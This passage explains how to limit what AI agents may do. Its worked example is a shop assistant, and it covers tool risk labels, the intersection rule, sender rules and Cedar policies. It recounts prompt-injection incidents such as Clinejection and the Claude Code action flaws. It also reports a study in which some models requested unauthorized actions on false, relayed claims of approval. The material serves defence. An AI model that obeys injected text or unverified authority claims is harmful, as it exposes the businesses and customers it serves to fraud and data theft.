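Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter, such as those inside an isolated sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

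Ayzenberg's answer resolves the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on which systems count as sensitive. If the shop forgot to count its payment service as sensitive, an agent that read strangers' emails and paid refunds would appear to have only properties A and C. The shop therefore has to grade its operations before applying the rule.

Meta accepts that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve warnings without reading them. It also expects the rule to suit some useful agents poorly, such as background processes that can't easily wait for a person. The clerks' assistant has all three properties when it reads the inbox, looks up customers and sends replies, so it would need a person's approval or another reliable check even for a reply that only gives a delivery date.

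### Whether to trust labels from tool makers

A business that connects tools made by other companies might want to reuse the makers' risk labels. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool. They indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes may be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether it interacts with outside systems. If a hint is missing, the host should assume the riskier answer.

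Nothing in the protocol enforces the hints, so a tool marked as read-only could still delete files. As the maintainers write in their post, "An untrusted server can lie". Under the specification, hosts should therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Many tools have no useful label. Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. The destructiveness hint applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value for it.

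Samples of well-known servers understate how many tools lack annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 randomly drawn tools had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a curated sample.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on destructive tools, which they defined as tools for which any call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, but the uncertainty is large (95% interval, 43% to 88%).

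Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as safe. They paired the destructive tools in their main sample with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which a call would run without approval fell from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining cases involved destructive tools wrongly annotated as safe. Users would also get many more unnecessary approval requests. For tools that weren't destructive, the share of pairs in which the user would have to approve a call rose from 32.5% to 82.6%.

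Even an accurate label can go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, many of them silently. Descriptions can also be wrong, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends checking a tool before making it available to a model. A host could keep a copy of each definition it has graded and suspend the tool if the definition changes, but this wouldn't catch code changes that leave the definition the same.

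The shop can reasonably accept a warning from any maker, since a false warning mainly leads to extra caution. It should let a "safe" label lower a grade only if it trusts the maker or has checked the code itself.

### Grades for the shop assistant

Three grades are enough for the shop. A low-risk call changes nothing and exposes at most one order. A medium-risk call exposes one customer's record or has an effect limited enough that the shop could tolerate a mistake. A high-risk call could lose the shop a large sum, send private data to an outsider or affect many customers at once.

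| Operation | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `search_help` | Low | The pages are already public |
| `read_order` | Low | It changes nothing and shows one order, although the address is private |
| `read_customer_record` | Medium | It shows one customer's contact details and history |
| `send_email` to the customer whose case is open | Medium | Nobody can recall the message, but it goes to someone the shop is already dealing with |
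| `send_email` to anyone else | High | It could carry private data to a stranger |
| `issue_refund` up to €50 | Medium | The money may be hard to recover, but the loss is small |
| `issue_refund` over €50 | High | A mistake or fraud could be expensive |
| `run_sql`, any command | High | It can read, change or delete everything its database account can reach |

The €50 limit is a business decision about how much the shop can afford to lose on one mistake. The host should apply it to the total refunded on an order, including earlier refunds. Otherwise an agent could pay out €2,000 in forty refunds of €50, each graded medium. A daily limit across all orders would catch the same refunds spread over forty orders.

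The host should compare an outgoing email's recipient with the customer's address in the shop's own records. It can't rely on an address in an incoming email, because an attacker could write "please use my new address". It also has to check every copied recipient, since one outsider is enough to make the call high-risk. If the host can't tell which customer's case is open, it should grade the email high-risk.

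## Establishing who is asking

A €40 refund is medium-risk whoever requests it, but the shop wants the assistant to issue it when a clerk asks and not when a customer asks in the web chat. The host therefore has to identify the source of the request before each call. It also needs a rule for combining the requester's permissions with the agent's.

### The intersection rule

Under the intersection rule, the host allows a call only if both the agent and the requester have permission to make it. Suppose the shop lets the assistant refund up to €500 on an order and lets clerks refund up to €50. When a clerk asks the assistant to issue a refund, the limit is €50. If the manager may refund up to €2,000, the limit for the manager's requests is €500, and the manager has to issue larger refunds without the assistant.

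If A is the set of calls the agent may make and R is the set the requester may make, the host allows only the calls in A ∩ R. If both have a limit on the same amount, the smaller limit applies. If the limits concern different things, both apply, and the result can be narrower than either party's permissions. For example, if the agent may refund only orders from the past 90 days and the clerk may refund only up to €50, a refund has to meet both conditions.

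The rule also prevents the confused deputy problem in the web chat, because the host refuses a `read_order` call for any order that isn't the customer's own.

Microsoft applies the same rule to ordinary applications that act for a signed-in user. Its *Configure permission for an application* states, "Your app can never have more privileges than the signed-in user." *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application with permission to update every user's profile in an organisation. Someone who runs that application can't update a colleague's profile unless they already had the right to.

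The shop's payment service can't apply the rule itself, because it sees only the shop's key. The host has to look up both limits and compare them with the requested amount before it attaches the key.

The intersection is only an upper limit. If the assistant were summarizing a clerk's inbox and a hostile email led it to pay refunds, the rule would limit the loss to €50 per order but wouldn't prevent it.

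### Access that follows the channel

Anthropic chose a different rule for Claude Tag, a product that lets teams use Claude in Slack. In a shared channel, Claude works through service accounts that an administrator has set up, and its tools depend on the channel. According to Anthropic, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked."

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons against always using the permissions of the person asking. When three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to use. Agents also schedule work for later and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off.

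A channel member who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. Administrators can avoid this by giving each channel only the access its least-privileged member is allowed. Otherwise, anyone who can add people to a channel can in effect give them access to its tools. By default, everyone in the connected Slack workspace can use Claude in the channels it has joined, even without a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*.

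Claude Tag does consider who is asking in some cases. When someone with a connected Claude account sends it a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses that account and the person's own connections to other services. In a channel, Claude can use a member's personal connections for a task they requested, if they agree. Requests from other people in the same thread use only the channel's access. Anthropic also plans to offer the intersection rule as an optional check, so that Claude would act only when both the channel and the requesting user have permission.

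Access by channel works well when everyone in the channel has the same rights. But the shop's clerks and manager share the staff console and have different rights. If the shop considered only the channel, it would have to give clerks the manager's tools or limit the manager to the clerks' tools.

### OpenClaw's rules for individual senders

To apply different rules to a clerk and the manager, the host needs reliable evidence of who sent each message. OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting lets operators vary an agent's tools by sender. The setting applies to one turn at a time, meaning one incoming message and the agent's work in response.

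The sender's identity has to come from the channel adapter, the software that connects OpenClaw to a service such as Slack or WhatsApp. OpenClaw doesn't take it from the text of the message, so a clerk who types "this is the manager" doesn't get the manager's tool access.

A rule can identify the sender in several ways, and OpenClaw looks for a match in this order:

1. The channel together with the sender's ID on it
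2. The sender's ID alone
3. The sender's phone number
4. The sender's username
5. The sender's display name
6. A wildcard that covers everyone

An operator could, for instance, use the wildcard rule to deny everyone the shell and write a separate rule for the one person who needs it. The rule with that person's ID would match before the wildcard.

Operators can write these rules for all agents or for one agent. If an agent's own rule matches the sender, it overrides the matching global rule, even if the agent's rule is empty. Suppose a global rule denies `run_sql` to a particular clerk, and the clerks' agent has an empty rule for the same clerk. The global rule would no longer apply, so an operator who assumed that an empty rule changes nothing would have removed a restriction by accident. OpenClaw's ordinary lists of allowed and denied tools still apply, so a ban there would still hold.

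Operators can also set sender rules for a single group chat. In an example from OpenClaw's *Groups*, the default for all Telegram groups denies the tool that runs commands. The rules for one group also deny reading and writing files, but a rule for one member's numeric ID lets that member use the command tool. OpenClaw checks the group's sender rules first, then the group's general rules, then the defaults for all groups. The member's rule has no effect if the global policy denies the tool.

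People can change some identifiers, so the type a rule uses matters. In older versions of OpenClaw, a rule didn't have to specify whether it referred to an ID or a name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32039* (2026) describes how a rule for a privileged sender could therefore match someone else with the same display name or username. OpenClaw fixed this by adding a prefix for each type of identifier and treating identifiers without a prefix in old rules as IDs.

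A similar mistake appeared in another control a few months later. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that OpenClaw's list of approved Slack senders could match a display name that the user could change, and rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10. Operators could still recreate this weakness by writing `toolsBySender` rules based on display names, so IDs are safer.

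Even a stable ID proves only which account sent a message. The shop can identify clerks by their staff console sign-in and web chat customers by their customer accounts. A visitor who hasn't signed in should get only `search_help`, even if they know an order number, because anyone could guess a number like 4127.

### Who can start the agent

The host has to decide whether a sender may start the agent before deciding which tools that sender gets. OpenClaw's default for direct messages is pairing. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown sender receives a code, which expires after an hour, and the agent ignores their messages until the operator approves the code. Approval for direct messages doesn't extend to group chats, which have their own list of approved senders.

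In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added an agent to sort issues, the reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. They didn't have it check who was asking, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent also had shell access. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan explains that the issue's title went directly into the model's prompt, so a stranger could use it to make the agent run commands.

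The agent's GitHub token had limited permissions, but its shell could change stored files that a nightly release process later used. An attacker could have obtained the credentials for publishing Cline to its users this way. Under the intersection rule, the agent would have had no shell in these runs, because a stranger has no right to run commands on Cline's systems.

adnanthekhan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several attempts to reach Cline had failed. Cline removed the agent that day but revoked the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. That version installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. adnanthekhan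 considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it.

Anthropic's Claude Code action runs the company's coding agent in GitHub projects. By default, it checked that whoever started it had permission to change the project. However, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the check also accepted any account whose name had GitHub's standard ending for bots. Anthropic's code treated these accounts as trusted tools installed by a project's administrators, but anyone can register a bot and use it to open an issue on any public project.

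Only one of the action's two modes had a second check that the account belonged to a human. An attacker could have started the agent in the other mode, injected instructions through the issue and obtained a token with permission to change the project's code. Anthropic used the action in the action's own project, so an attacker could have passed malicious code on to every project that depends on the action. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, Anthropic fixed it within four days, and RyotaK published the details in June.

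The bot's name showed what kind of account it was, but the check needed to verify what that account was allowed to do in the project. The shop could make the same mistake by trusting every request from an internal address or every account labelled "system".

### Whose text reaches the model

A host can correctly check who is making a request and still give the model text from people who are not allowed to start the agent. OpenClaw therefore distinguishes trigger authorization, which controls who can start the agent, from context visibility, which controls what additional text the model receives. That text includes quoted messages, earlier posts in a thread and details of forwarded messages.

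OpenClaw has three settings for context visibility:

| Setting | What the model receives besides the request |
|---|---|
| `all` (default) | All additional text, whoever wrote it |
| `allowlist` | Only text from approved senders |
| `allowlist_quote` | Text from approved senders, plus the one message the requester explicitly quoted |

Many group chats need the default. If a colleague asks the agent to summarize a discussion, the agent has to read posts by people who aren't allowed to give it orders. The third setting is a compromise for someone who wants help with a stranger's message, since that person chose to include it.

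OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) describes a failure of this filtering. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2, the list of approved senders didn't apply to earlier messages in a Slack thread. An unapproved person could post in a thread, and when an approved user replied there, the unapproved person's text entered the model's context. The entry rates the severity at 2.3 out of 10. The unapproved person couldn't start the agent or call a tool directly, so the attack worked only if an approved user replied and the model then followed the planted text.

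Claude Tag has a stricter option, which lets an organisation restrict Claude by role. According to Anthropic, if an excluded member replies in a thread that an allowed member started, Claude receives notice that a message has arrived but doesn't receive its text.

Text can also change between the check and the moment the agent reads it. RyotaK found that an attacker who had gained the right to edit issues could wait for a trusted user to start the Claude Code action from an issue, then change the issue before the agent read it. The agent would read the attacker's text as if the trusted user had written it. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after it has started.

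That remedy works only if the check and the cut-off time refer to the same event. *Claude Code Action Bug*, which Sood wrote for CodeAnt AI, a company that sells code-review software, reports that they referred to different events in a later version of the action. As a result, people who were allowed to sort issues but not change code could add text to the agent's context. A safer method is to save a copy of the request when the host checks the requester, and give the model that copy.

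### Conversations with several people

A host that filters out strangers must still determine which permissions apply when several approved people share a conversation. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant for a €300 refund on order 4127, and the host refuses because the clerk's limit is €50. The manager then joins the conversation and asks the assistant to finish any outstanding work. The model calls `issue_refund` again because the clerk's request is still in the conversation. Nobody is attacking the shop, but the manager may not know that the outstanding work includes the refund.

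The shop could handle this in three ways.

| Choice | What happens to the €300 refund | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the current sender | The host allows it, because the limit for the manager's requests is €500 | Earlier text from others can influence a privileged person's turn |
| Judge by the least trusted contributor | The host refuses it, because the clerk's €50 limit still applies | One person with few permissions limits everyone |
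| Isolate sessions | The model never sees the clerk's request in the manager's session | Nobody can continue a colleague's work without passing on the history |

`toolsBySender` sets tool access according to the current sender, so each person keeps their usual tools and a clerk can't directly use the manager's tools. But OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* warns that text from another person can influence a turn that the agent's owner started. OpenClaw therefore treats sender rules only as an extra layer of defence.

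Claude Tag's rule for personal connections has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, Claude should treat other people's posts in the thread as information and take instructions only from the person who requested the task. The host can check who requested the task, but whether someone else's post influences the work depends on the model.

The host can avoid relying on the model in this way by setting permissions according to the least trusted contributor. In the strictest version, a conversation has only the permissions shared by everyone whose text is in it. The host has to track every contributor, and permissions can only fall as more people join. Someone with few permissions could disable the agent for a whole team by posting a message. Claude Tag has a simpler version of this restriction. By default, Claude doesn't operate in any channel that includes a guest, and it never operates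 in channels shared with another company.

The sender of an email in the context has no permissions at the shop, so counting the sender as a contributor would leave the clerk with no tools as soon as the assistant opened the inbox. The shop should count only requesters when deciding which tools are available, and handle emails through separate rules about content sources.

Isolating sessions keeps other people's text out of the context from the start. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages in one session, which suits a personal assistant with a single user. If several people can message the agent, OpenClaw recommends a setting that gives each combination of channel and sender its own session. An operator can also link one person's accounts on different channels so that their conversations share a session.

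Separate sessions can still share files and memory. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes an arrangement that gives the owner's direct messages full access to the computer and runs group chats in a sandbox with fewer tools, but the agent uses the same workspace and memory for both. Text from a group could then reach the owner's session through a saved note. OpenClaw recommends using a second agent if the two must never mix.

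In the web chat, isolation is clearly best, since customers are strangers and have no reason to share a conversation. On the staff console, however, clerks and the manager need to see each other's work. The host could apply the lowest refund limit among the staff who have written in a conversation. This would inconvenience the manager little, since they can open a new conversation to pay a larger refund. Access to tools that read data could still depend on the current sender, as long as clerks can't see what the assistant shows the manager.

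### Scheduled jobs

The nightly job runs without a user, so the host has no user permissions to compare with the agent's. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access, in which an application acts for a signed-in user, from app-only access, in which it acts under its own identity. A scheduled job usually needs app-only access. No user's permissions then limit what the application may do, so the job's own permissions have to be narrow.

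Suppose the shop's software gives the nightly job a list of late orders, and the assistant checks each one and emails the customer. The job needs `read_order` and `send_email`, and it should be able to email only the customer whose order it has just checked. It doesn't need to issue refunds, though a clerk does.

OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes how an operator can restrict the tools for each job. A job can also run in a new session each time, which keeps harmless preferences, such as the choice of model, but doesn't inherit elevated access or the origin of an earlier conversation. Otherwise, a job could keep permissions that someone had granted for a different purpose.

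The host also has to control who can create a job. Otherwise, a clerk who may refund only €50 could schedule a €300 refund for midnight, when the job's permissions would apply instead of the clerk's. In chats, OpenClaw lets only the owner use the scheduling tool, whatever the operator's other settings. Some OpenClaw jobs run a command directly, without a model. The agent's tool restrictions don't apply to these jobs, and creating one requires administrator rights.

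Claude Tag lets any channel member create a scheduled job. This gives the member no extra access, because the job runs with the channel's credentials, which every member can already use through Claude. The same rule would be less safe at the shop, where people on the same channel have different limits.

The shop could let clerks create jobs if the host applied the intersection rule to the job and its creator. The host should recheck the creator's permissions at each run, since the clerk may have changed roles or left. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on remembered checks.

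### Authority passed between agents

When one agent asks another to act, the second often has only the first one's word that somebody approved the action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how models respond to such claims. They distinguish three relationships: which agents can send each other messages, which people or services can approve an action, and which agents can call the tool that carries it out. An agent that passes on the message "the expense is approved" may have no right to approve expenses.

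Zhu and colleagues measured how far a model relied on a claim that would justify a protected action, such as paying a reimbursement. The model could request the action, choose a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had two versions in which the model saw the same text, but the claim was true in one and false in the other, so the model couldn't tell from the text whether it was true.

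Some claims came with a proof of approval, a set of signed statements that a program checked before carrying out an action. The program verified that the signatures were genuine and recent and covered that exact action, and that the signers included a group whose approval was sufficient under the policy. One experiment with 48 tasks included invalid proofs for false claims.

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
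|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the program rejects every invalid proof. The middle column shows that without the program, two of the four models would have carried out the unauthorized action in more than half of the trials. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the correct approval status, and it chose a safe next step every time.

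In a smaller experiment with 24 tasks, a delegation of authority with an authenticated signature made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to request the action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the signature made the models more willing to act without helping them tell whether the claim was true.

Evidence of identity alone had less consistent effects. In another experiment, telling the model that the system had verified the source made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false claims, or to Llama, which acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron went from acting on 50% of the false claims to 0%, but it also acted on far fewer true ones. These differences are a good reason to leave the check to a program.

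The program has a limit too, because it can verify who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true. Zhu and colleagues describe this limit with a measure called the authority cut. For an action x, let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of groups whose joint approval is sufficient. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬ₓ

If one signature is enough, κ(x) = 1, and an attacker who controls that signer can obtain a valid proof for a false claim. If any two of three managers must sign, κ(x) = 2, so the attacker needs to control two of them. This assumes that the signers keep their keys separate and that the honest ones don't sign false claims.

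Requiring more signatures can also prevent legitimate actions. In one experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. All these experiments used artificial tasks, and some didn't cover all four models, so the percentages don't show how often real systems fail. But a program that checks every proof before the tool runs will reject invalid ones whichever model makes the request.

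At the shop, the web chat agent might tell the clerks' agent that a customer is entitled to a €40 refund. The host should attach a record of the original requester that neither model can change, and apply the intersection rule to everyone in the chain. The clerks' agent may refund up to €500, but the customer isn't allowed to authorize any refund, so the host refuses the call. If the web chat agent opens a ticket instead and a clerk decides to pay, the clerk becomes the requester and the €50 limit applies. The host should still check in the order system whether the parcel came back damaged, because the clerk's sign-in doesn't prove this.

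## Writing the access rules

The shop's staff would understand "clerks may refund up to €50", but a program must also be told how to recognize a clerk, which number to compare with 50, and what to do if another rule conflicts with this one.

Such checks are hard to audit when they are scattered through the code of every tool, according to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A policy language keeps the rules in one place. AWS uses its open-source policy language, Cedar, in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its service for running agents. Policy became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, checks each tool call against the rules before passing it on.

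### The parts of a rule

A Cedar rule has an effect, a scope and usually a condition, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope specifies who is making the call (the principal), which operation it is (the action) and what the operation applies to (the resource). The condition limits the rule to certain cases. The shop's rule for clerks' refunds could look like this, with a real gateway's long identifier shortened to `shop-gateway`:

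```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  principal.hasTag("channel") &&
  principal.getTag("channel") == "staff_console" &&
  context.input.refund_total <= 50
};
```

The scope covers anyone who signed in through OAuth, and the condition narrows this to clerks on the staff console. The condition checks tags, which are facts from the user's sign-in token, so the shop's sign-in system has to put the role and channel in that token. The model can't change these facts, but it writes the call's arguments, which appear in the rule under `context.input`.

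According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in AgentCore is always the gateway, so the rule can't name an order as its resource, and facts about the order have to be passed as arguments. Here, `refund_total` is the requested amount plus everything the shop has already refunded on the order. The host should calculate this total and overwrite whatever the model wrote, because otherwise the model could get any refund approved by writing 0. The model must also be unable to reach the gateway except through the host.

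The number 50 in the last condition sets the shop's boundary between medium-risk and high-risk refunds, because operation risk has no field of its own. Such a boundary is easy to get slightly wrong. In AWS's introductory example, the requirement is a refund of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for `< 500` and so refuses a refund of exactly $500. Units cause similar errors. If the shop's refund tool counted in cents, the rule above would let clerks refund only fifty cents.

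### Refusal by default and prohibitions

AgentCore decides each call in three steps:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches, it refuses the call.
2. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, it allows the call.
3. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in OpenClaw's sender rules, where a match on a person's ID takes precedence over the wildcard.

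Prohibitions are useful even when refusal is the default. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that they protect against permissions that turn out too broad. If the shop writes the manager's €2,000 limit as a permission and the assistant's €500 limit as a prohibition, Cedar applies the intersection rule automatically. The €500 limit also holds if someone later writes a careless permission for all staff.

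If permissions overrode prohibitions instead, any new permission could allow something the shop had deliberately blocked. The person adding the permission would have to read all the existing rules to check whether it did.

A prohibition can have an exception, which begins with `unless`. The exception stops the prohibition from applying but doesn't grant permission. If the shop forbids `run_sql` unless the requester is the manager, the manager can run a query only if another rule permits it.

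AgentCore also uses the rules to shorten the tool list. When an agent requests the list, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would block regardless of the arguments.

### What a rule can't refer to

A rule can't look anything up in the shop's database. It also can't define new kinds of object, such as an order with an owner, so the shop can't directly write "customers may read their own orders". The host has to look up the order's owner and add it to the call as an argument, so the rule can compare it with the customer ID in the sign-in token.

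Amazon has extended the feature during 2026, and its documentation isn't entirely consistent. AWS's schema page still lists the tool's input as the only information available from the request, except in content checks, where the tool's output is also available. But AWS's *Temporal policies* describes conditions on the current time and earlier events in the session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says a rule can also use scores from content filters, such as an estimate of whether a text contains a prompt injection.

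Even with these additions, no field records why the model made a call, so the clerks' rule would still allow a €40 refund prompted by a hostile email. A content filter might catch the email, but its score is only an estimate.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples of other requirements that the rules can't express. One is "Act in the customer's best financial interest", which isn't a condition on any particular call. A rule can refuse a message that contains a social security number, but it can't remove the number and let the rest through. It can check the time of day but not whether today is a bank holiday.

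The way a requester signs in can also limit what the rules can check. Programs that authenticate through Amazon's own identity system have no tags, so a rule can match them only by their identifier. If the shop's gateway uses OAuth, the nightly job should have its own token with a role such as `nightly_job`, not use a clerk's.

### Conditions on earlier events

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable calls. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. In August 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to what the agent has already done.

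AgentCore keeps a history of each session, with up to three kinds of event for each tool. A request event records that the agent made a call, a response event records a successful result, and an error event records a refusal or failure. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to build conditions from these events.

Some conditions depend on the result of an earlier tool call. The shop could let the agent email only addresses that `read_customer_record` returned in the same session within the past hour. This would stop the agent from emailing an address that the model invented or took from a hostile email. It is weaker than checking which customer's case is open, because the agent could read a second customer's record and then send that person the first customer's details.

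Other conditions count calls or add up amounts. The shop could refuse a clerk's fourth refund within an hour, or any refund that takes the clerk's total for the day above €500. The count includes the current call, so a limit of three blocks the fourth call.

A limit on a total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. The shop's `refund_total` has the same weakness unless the host includes refunds still in progress.

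Amazon's pages appear to disagree about whether a rule that counts requests includes refused ones. AWS's reference page says the history has a request event for "each authorized request", but AWS's post on plain-language rules says a refused refund still counts towards a limit on attempts. If refused refunds do count, a clerk who mistakenly asks for €480 and gets a refusal could use up nearly all of a €500 daily total without refunding anyone. The shop should test this before relying on such a rule.

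All these conditions apply within one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session ID. AWS therefore warns against using a count to restrain a caller who could start a new session. At the shop, the host could give each clerk one session ID for the whole day. But changing any of these rules ends the open sessions and resets the totals to zero, and no condition can cover more than the last 24 hours. An important limit, such as the total refunded on an order, is safer kept in the shop's own records.

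### Expressing "ask a person"

The shop wants a clerk's €120 refund to go to the manager for a decision, but Cedar and Dogwood can only permit or forbid. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a research language for agents' permissions that can also return "Pause", which holds a call back when a requirement is still missing. In AgentCore, the shop has to express a pause as a refusal that becomes a permission once an approval is on record.

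To do this, the shop adds a seventh tool, `request_approval`, which shows the manager the order number and refund total and returns the manager's answer. It then writes another refund rule for clerks, with the same scope, role and channel as before but for totals over €50 and up to €500. The rule also has this condition:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"Shop___request_approval"::response{
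      eventResource:      resource,
      input.order:        context.input.order,
      input.refund_total: context.input.refund_total,
      output.approved:    true
    }
}
```

When the clerk asks for the €120 refund, the gateway refuses the call. The host sends the manager an approval request, waits for the answer to enter the session history, and submits the refund again. The gateway now finds a matching approval less than 30 minutes old and allows the call. The clerk also needs permission to use `request_approval`, because an approval request that the gateway refuses never produces a response.

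The gateway gives the same refusal whether a clerk asks for €120 or a customer asks for €20, so the host needs its own list of the refusals that a person can lift. The host also has to make sure that the answer comes from the manager's own sign-in, because the rule checks only that the result was `true`. Counting approval events can't establish that two different people approved something, because the same person could have approved twice.

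AWS demonstrates a different version for a bank, with a rule that forbids refunds over $500 unless a supervisor approved that charge in the past 30 minutes. The approval tool takes only the charge number, so a supervisor's approval of a $600 refund would also cover a $5,000 refund on the same charge. The shop avoids this by matching the total as well as the order.

The bank's version would be safer if someone later wrote an overly broad permission, because the prohibition would still require approval. But it depends on a permission for large refunds, so if someone deleted the prohibition, those refunds would need no approval. Deleting the shop's approval rule would leave clerks able to refund no more than €50. The shop's version is the better choice if few people can add permissions.

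An approval should also work only once. At the shop, the refund total rises after the first €120 refund, so a second refund on the same order no longer matches the approval. Two identical calls made at the same moment could still both get through. AWS's pattern for single-use approvals appears to have the same gap, because an approval stays valid until the first transfer has finished. Agenra instead uses up the approval before the tool runs. If the refund then fails, the clerk has to ask the manager again, which is reasonable because it avoids refunding twice.

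### Combining rules from different people

The shop's owner, the developer of the assistant and the clerk using it may all want to set rules. A clerk might want the assistant never to send an email from their session. The owner's rules should set the outer limit, and the developer and the clerk should only be able to restrict access further.

One way to guarantee this is to extend the intersection rule to all three layers, so the assistant may make only calls that the owner, the developer and the user all allow. Agenra does this with two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's limits. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the second email fails.

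AgentCore works differently if everyone's rules are in the same set. One matching permission is enough, whoever wrote it. With P for the calls that each person's rules permit and F for the calls they forbid, the assistant may make the calls in

(P_owner ∪ P_developer ∪ P_user) − (F_owner ∪ F_developer ∪ F_user)

A developer who can add permissions could give clerks access to `run_sql` unless the owner has explicitly forbidden it. To prevent this, the owner can write all the permissions and let others add only prohibitions.

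Adding a condition to an exception can make a rule more permissive, even though the condition looks like a restriction. AWS describes a rule that permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. If someone changes the exception to apply only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items, it covers fewer orders, so the rule permits more discounts. An order of 73 limited-edition items would then get a discount that the original rule refused.

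Broadening an exception to a prohibition gives an agent more access. If the owner forbids emails to outsiders and the developer can add "unless the recipient is a courier", the developer can overrule the owner. Only the person responsible for a rule should be able to change its exceptions. OpenClaw's empty agent rules cause a similar problem because they cancel a global restriction without anyone writing an exception.

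Cedar's analysis tool can detect such changes. It compares the old and new rules and reports, for each operation, whether the new set allows more calls. In the discount example, it labels the new rules "more permissive". If a change by a developer or clerk gets this label, the shop could automatically reject it.

When permissions have usage limits, giving more access can stop legitimate work. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent is allowed to delete object A once and object B once. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either object. The system always uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the permission needed for B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can now delete A twice.

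Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for this problem and tested it on 51 rule changes they had written. It approved all 21 changes that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. A change it approves can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every workflow intact but also allows a second email. The shop can avoid the overlap by tying each approval to one order and one total.

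### Rules translated from plain language

Someone who knows the shop's refund policy may not know Cedar. Amazon therefore offers a tool in which a language model translates written rules into Cedar or Dogwood. According to AWS, the tool splits a document into individual requirements, sets aside those it can't express, and translates the rest. A compiler then checks that each rule is well formed and refers to tools and arguments that exist. If it finds an error, the model tries again.

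For Cedar rules, the analysis tool also looks for logical mistakes by turning the rules into mathematical formulas. AWS gives examples of three kinds:

| Problem | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible condition | The customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | The rule never allows anything |
| Condition that is always true | The order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 | The rule allows every bulk discount |
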